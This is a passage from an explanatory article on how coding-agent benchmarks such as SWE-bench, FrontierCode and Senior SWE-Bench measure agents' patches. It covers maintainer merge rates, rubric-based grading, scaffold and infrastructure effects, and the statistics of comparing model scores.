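It is unclear whether the gap between the test score and the rate at which maintainers would merge patches is growing. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5 points. For models that led the field when they were released, the difference is 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

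### What METR's result doesn't cover

The agents had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study is Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't cover the models that now score above 90%.

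The conditions also differed from ordinary review. The maintainers judged patches for old issues without the automatic checks that projects normally run on every pull request. They may have recognised some human patches that their own projects had merged, which would raise the human baseline and widen the gap.

METR also assumed that a maintainer would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where a valid patch had failed the tests. With so few issues, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 19%, and Aggarwal and Hu's estimate for Verified is even higher. A higher rate would narrow the gap somewhat.

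Agents' pull requests are accepted much more often on GitHub itself. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.48% of 33,596 such pull requests. OpenAI's Codex opened almost two thirds of the 33,596 and had a merge rate of 82.59%. The other agents had a combined merge rate of about 51%, and GitHub's Copilot, among them, had a rate of 43.04%. Documentation changes had the highest merge rate, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

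These rates don't contradict METR's. On GitHub, someone can pick a task that suits the agent, ask for corrections, and discard a bad patch before anyone else sees it. A tool that opens a pull request only after its user has looked at the code will also have a higher acceptance rate than one that opens it straight away.

Merged code can still be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of needing a fix in a later pull request were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work as for the human work. In 69.6% of cases, the same agent supplied the fix.

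### FrontierCode

Asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, maintainers instead wrote down in advance what they would require of a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to build. The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent also gets the project's guidelines on tests and style.

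| What a reviewer would check | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change does what the task asks | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the patch |
| Existing features still work, and the code builds and meets style rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are useful | The tests must fail on the old code |
| The patch stays within its task | Limits on the files and number of lines changed, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
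| The code is readable and follows the project's habits | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Each criterion has a weight, and some are blocking, which means the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the patch meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, let $w_i$ be the weight, and let $B$ be the set of blocking criteria. If the weights combine as an ordinary weighted average, the score is

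$$S=\Big(\prod_{i\in B}c_i\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the maintainers of the cooking library graded three patches for scaling a recipe, with these invented weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts come out right (blocking) | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Uses the library's own rounding function | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Adds a test that fails on the old code | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
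| Updates the manual | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Score | | 100% | 60% | 0% |

Patches B and C each meet criteria worth six of the ten points, but C scores zero because it fails the blocking criterion. The average score is 53%, although two of the three patches are fit to merge by the maintainers' standard. FrontierCode reports the share of patches fit to merge separately, as the pass rate. Because failing patches score zero, a model's main score can't be higher than its pass rate. The main score reflects both whether patches are fit to merge and how polished they are.

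The check on the agent's tests can accept a test that checks nothing useful. Any test that calls `scale_recipe` will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there. *SWE Atlas* uses a stricter check in its test-writing tasks. It replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing, and the agent's tests must pass before the replacement and fail after it.

### Tests that adapt to the patch

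FrontierCode also has an answer to the old problem of function names. If an agent calls its function `resize`, a tool named mutagent can have a language model change one line of the hidden test:

```python
from recipes import resize as scale_recipe
```

The rest of the test then runs as written. This lets the agent choose its own names, whereas for DeepSWE's behaviour-only tests, the prompt must include any name the tests call.

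The model may adapt too much. Mutagent can edit the program as well as the tests, so it could repair a fault or drop a requirement unnoticed. Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with loosened tests suggests this risk is real.

### Version 2.0

Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced it with tasks that have 43% more blocking criteria than those of version 1.1 and whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average.

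Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but an agent should infer from the code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
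| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Reviewers at Cognition often found that the merged code overlooked cases, and one automated audit found a security hole, which they reported to the project. Merged code is evidently an imperfect standard, as METR's 68% figure also suggests.

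### Senior SWE-Bench

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, from mid-2026, was made with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It has 100 tasks, half of them public, based on pull requests in 12 projects. The instructions to the agent are short and informal. One 549-character bug report describes a database backlog that grows for hours, while everything else seems to work, until somebody restarts the system. The agent has to start the software and investigate.

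For tasks that add a feature, a second agent writes new tests for each submitted patch. This validation agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and follows instructions written by an expert and hidden from the first agent. For the cooking library, the instructions might require a test that a soup for four scales correctly to six. The validation agent would then find the code in the patch that does the scaling and write a test that calls it.

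A patch that passes the fixed tests and the validation agent's tests counts as a basic solve. To count as a "tasteful" solve, it must also clear four limits that the Snorkel AI leaderboard lists:

- It earns more than half the points on the task's own criteria.
- Its measure of bloat stays below 2.
- Its fit with the project's habits rates above 2 out of 5.
- Its quality relative to the expert's solution rates above 2 out of 5.

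Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 give the last two ratings, and the benchmark averages them. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had a basic solve rate of 61.8% and a tasteful solve rate of 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 60.0% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working patches failed on quality, even though the quality thresholds are fairly low.

Scores from different dates don't seem comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 16.0% on an early leaderboard and 29.5% in November, with the same scaffold and effort setting. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 24.0% to 30.5%. The models hadn't changed, so the increases must come mostly from the tasks or the grading.

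### Whose taste do the criteria measure?

One of FrontierCode's published tasks shows how fine these judgements can be. The agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it for every warning. For a warning of two lines, the maintainer wants this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function and printed the second directly to `std::cerr`, the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way today, but if someone later made `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, the two lines would end up in different places.

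The maintainer's objection is sound, and in a real review the contributor could resolve it in a minute after one comment. In FrontierCode, however, the criterion is blocking, so the patch scores zero. The prompt requires the function in every warning but doesn't mention later lines, so the criterion resembles an over-strict test. Its defenders can reply that an experienced contributor would have written the code properly without being told.

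Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are subjective. Their task writers test the criteria by trying to get a bad solution accepted and a valid alternative rejected, and correct them if they succeed. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. A Cognition researcher reviews every task, and researchers solve some of the tasks themselves.

Cognition's announcement reports an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but describes it in one place as a lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check either claim. It also doesn't report how often two maintainers of the same project would agree on which criteria should block a merge, and METR's baseline suggests that they would often disagree.

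### Checking the model graders

Snorkel AI tests its validation agent three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty patch. It drops a task if the agent doesn't reliably accept the reference solution, or if the agent accepts the empty patch. An agent that wrongly rejected the reference solution in 10% of runs would still have a 73% chance of accepting it all three times ($0.9^3\approx 0.73$). An empty patch is also the easiest kind of wrong answer to recognise. The check doesn't cover the harder cases, which are patches that are almost right, or right but built differently from the reference.

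According to Snorkel AI (2026), the benchmark's makers discard fewer than 5% of trials because of validation agent errors. They also calibrated the quality ratings against human reviewers but give no rate of agreement. The judge models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models hold the top nine places for tasteful solves. Gemini 4 Argon ranks fifth on basic solves and tenth on tasteful ones. Its code may be less tidy, or the judges may prefer code that resembles their own. Ratings of the same patches by human reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each one would help settle this.

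When a model grader and the tests disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scored 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified against written criteria without running them. Some patches that failed the tests scored high, and some that passed scored low. A failing patch can score high if it meets most requirements but misses the one the tests depend on, and a passing patch can score low if the tests check very little. The criteria or the grader can also be wrong.

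### Can Cognition rank its own models?

Cognition sells coding agents and lists its own model, SWE-2, on FrontierCode. The latest results don't suggest favouritism, since SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models in the table when version 2.0 replaced version 1.1. But Cognition still chooses the tasks and criteria, and it can study them while training its next model, whereas its competitors can't see them.

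Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the 132 tasks of version 2.0 three times each in its own scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and GPT-6 Astra 42%, very close to Cognition's figures. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, compared with 19.3% in Cognition's table. The scaffold may explain that difference, or the two companies may have tested different releases of the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition ran models in several scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and its own Devin.

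The outside run confirms the two leading models' scores under Cognition's criteria, but it doesn't show whether the projects' maintainers would merge the patches that pass. To find out, someone would have to repeat METR's study with FrontierCode patches and maintainers who hadn't written the criteria.

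## When does a higher score mean a better model?

A higher score is good evidence of a better model if both models ran under the same conditions and the gap is too large for chance or faulty tests to explain. Many published comparisons don't meet the first requirement because developers test their models in different scaffolds, with different limits and on different machines. Any of these differences can change a score by more than the gap between the leading models.

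### One model, several scores

CAIS ran five models on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. It ran three of them again in OpenAI's Codex and compared the results with the developers' own figures:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
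| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 points in the shared scaffold. Running GPT-5.4 in Codex recovers a little over half of the points it lost in the shared scaffold, and the rest of the loss presumably comes from other differences in set-up.

The choice of scaffold can also hide a large difference between models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested two open models, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark of the same name), on SWE-bench Verified. In a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview was trained, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%.

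*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among the 134 public entries on the Verified leaderboard. With nine different scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries come from different teams and dates, so the scaffold may not explain the whole range. Subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold wouldn't correct for its effect, because one scaffold can beat another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lose to it with GPT-4o.

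The choice of scaffold still affects newer models' scores, though by varying amounts. Switching scaffolds moves GPT-5's Verified score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a small version of Verified fell from 68% to 34% when a general-purpose scaffold replaced SWE-agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, however, reports that the scaffold changed the cost of open models more than their accuracy.

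A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software that serves language models to users, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. In their developers' own scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% (Codex) and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% (Claude Code). The benchmark has 53 tasks, so the drops amount to one task for GPT-5.6 Sol and three for Claude Opus 5.

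### What a shared scaffold can compare

The Bash Only leaderboard, now the default view of Verified on the SWE-bench website, avoids this problem by running every model in mini-SWE-agent. The team doesn't tune this scaffold to raise scores. But mini-SWE-agent's two versions differ both in how the model issues commands and in how they treat temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. According to the website, version 1 sets temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 doesn't set it.

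A shared scaffold can still favour some models, because others may have trained with tools it lacks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 72.4% in SWE-agent with its editing tools and 72.7% in the developer's scaffold. Bash Only therefore compares how well models work with a bare command line. Someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code needs scores for those products. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends comparing the models themselves by running them all in several scaffolds and reporting how much the ranking changes.

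### Limits, machines and missing tasks

Epoch AI publishes its full method for SWE-bench Verified, which shows how many choices go into a single score. The prompt lists the tools and the token budget and includes an instruction not to modify the tests. The model gets a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Each run may use up to 2 million new tokens and re-read up to 20 million stored ones, which is more than agents need unless they get stuck in a loop.

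In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models, and its default graph now omits the older results. Anyone who compares an old Epoch score with a new one may mistake the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the models.

Leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks, as Epoch AI does, changes a model's score by at most 3.2 percentage points, for example if the model solves all the other 484 and none of the 16.

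Tight limits can affect scores much more. Loosening them added 25 points to Claude Sonnet 4's score on SWE-bench Pro. Some models also have a setting for how long they reason before acting. On SWE-rebench, the high setting nearly doubled the resolve rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

Extra attempts also raise a score. The usual measure, pass@1, is the chance of success in a single attempt, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts passes. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on Lite, it resolved an average of 17.9% of the tasks per run, and 32.7% in at least one run. Users get the higher rate only if they have a way to pick out the passing patch without the hidden tests.

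A model's score also depends partly on the memory available to it during the test. Segato (2026), in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, describes experiments at Anthropic that varied only the computing resources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, removing the resource limits raised the score by 6 points over strict limits. Some agents start by installing large software packages, and a strict limit shuts the container down before they reach the problem. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Segato advises scepticism about gaps under 3 points unless both set-ups are documented and match.

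More computing power can also cause failures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that a test program that chose its own number of parallel workers started up to 128 for small test files, then crashed without running a test. The benchmark capped the number of workers at four.

### How much can chance explain?

Suppose the tasks in a benchmark are a random sample from a large supply of similar tasks. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is

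$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 80% on 500 tasks, this is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/500}\approx0.018$, or 1.8 points. A 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide:

| Score | Tasks | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 2.3 points | ±4.5 points |
| 70% | 113 | 4.3 points | ±8.4 points |

The 300 tasks could be SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 DeepSWE. For a single language in a multilingual set, the margin is wider still.

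The formula works badly near 100%. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks of the repaired SWE-bench Pro, and the formula gives a margin of 0.6 points, which puts the upper end at 100%. The makers instead use the Wilson interval, which runs from 98.4% to 99.8% and so extends further below the score than above it.

The score is useful as a guide to other tasks, since hardly anyone needs the same 500 old Python issues fixed again. Its margin of error should therefore include the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this error doesn't matter to someone who cares only about these particular tasks.

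### What repeated runs can and can't fix

Agents don't behave the same way every time. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 set-ups ten times each on Verified, and each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, because tiny rounding differences in the software that runs a model can still change a word.

A one-word difference can decide whether a model solves a task. In django-9296, the task is to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator`. Two runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then planned to "search" for the class. It looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax. In the second run, it planned to "check" the source code, searched a whole folder and solved the task.

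Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of solving task $i$ in one run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into two parts. With $K$ runs of every task, it is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\text{average of }x_i(1-x_i)}{K}\right).$$

More runs per task shrink only the second part. The first part comes from the choice of tasks, so reducing it takes more tasks. In Miller's example, the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\text{Var}(x)$ equal to 1/12 and the average of $x_i(1-x_i)$ equal to 1/6. On 500 tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 percentage points with one run and 1.5 with five, and further runs could not bring it below about 1.3.

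Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point gain on the same tasks takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. The agents they tested averaged between 16% and 64%. Models that score near 100% vary less between runs because they fail few tasks. At 96% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about 0.9 points if task outcomes are independent.

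### Comparing models task by task

Two models that attempt the same tasks tend to find the same ones easy. Comparing their totals ignores this and treats each score as if it came from a separate exam. A paired comparison looks only at the tasks on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only model A solved and $c$ the number that only model B solved. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and

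$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Liu and colleagues report that neighbouring entries among the top thirty on Verified typically differ on 61 tasks, which one entry solves and the other fails. To be convincingly better, one entry would therefore need to solve at least 39 of those tasks against the other's 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. If only the total scores were known, two entries near 75% would have to differ by about 27 tasks.

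Adjacent entries typically differed by a single task, and the paired test found no significant difference within any of the 29 adjacent pairs. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other didn't. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their scores differed only because of the remaining 164. These entries date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't include the models that now score above 90%.

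If a statistical test finds no significant difference between two entries, they may still differ. The same method can detect large differences. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, it distinguished the entries in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

A paired test requires task-by-task results, which many announcements omit. Wang offers a rule of thumb for those cases, based on comparisons of many pairs of models. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 80% on 500 tasks, a gap under 3.5 points is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

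### Many tasks from one project

All these calculations treat the tasks as independent. But nearly half of the tasks in Verified come from Django, so a model that understands Django well does better on many tasks at once.

Suppose 230 of 500 tasks come from one project, and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of only 0.02. That is roughly what would happen if success rates typically differed by about 6 points from project to project. Even if all the other tasks were independent, the squared standard error would grow by a factor of

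$$1+\frac{230\times229\times0.02}{500}\approx3.1.$$

The margin for an 80% score would rise from 3.5 to 6.2 points. The correlation in this example is invented, but the effect can be large in real tests. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Wang's rule of thumb ignores such groups. The wider margin applies to predictions about other projects, so it matters less to a team that works only on Django.

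### How faulty tests can change a ranking

Errors by the verifier don't average out over more tasks. Take two invented models, A and B, which write correct patches for 80% and 70% of the tasks. If the tests reject 20% of each model's correct patches and accept 10% of its wrong ones, the measured scores are

$$s_A=0.80\times0.80+0.20\times0.10=66\%,$$

$$s_B=0.70\times0.80+0.30\times0.10=59\%.$$

A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7, and confirming the smaller lead takes about twice as many tasks.

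Now suppose B is better at guessing or remembering the names that over-strict tests demand, so that the tests reject only 5% of its correct patches. Its score becomes

$$s_B=0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.10=69.5\%,$$

and the weaker model leads by 3.5 points. A larger benchmark with the same faults would only make this false lead look more certain.

Faults on this scale are plausible, since OpenAI judged about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks broken. Repairing tasks also helps some systems' scores more than others. When Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, the score for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%, more than for any other combination tested.

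### What to look for beside a score

- The version of the benchmark and the number of tasks attempted. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that a change in the first digit means agents must run again, a change in the second means old work needs regrading, and a change in the third leaves scores valid.
- The exact model, its effort setting, and the scaffold with its version. Only 61 of the 134 Verified entries that Liu and colleagues examined name a single usable model.
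- The number of attempts per task, and how the system chose between them.
- The limits on steps, tokens, time and hardware. CAIS, for example, states that each task had 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes for the agent.
- Whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's later history, where it might find the published fix.
- Whether the margin of error covers the choice of tasks as well as repeated runs.
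- Results for each task, with the patches if possible, so that others can make a paired comparison and regrade the work when someone finds a faulty test.
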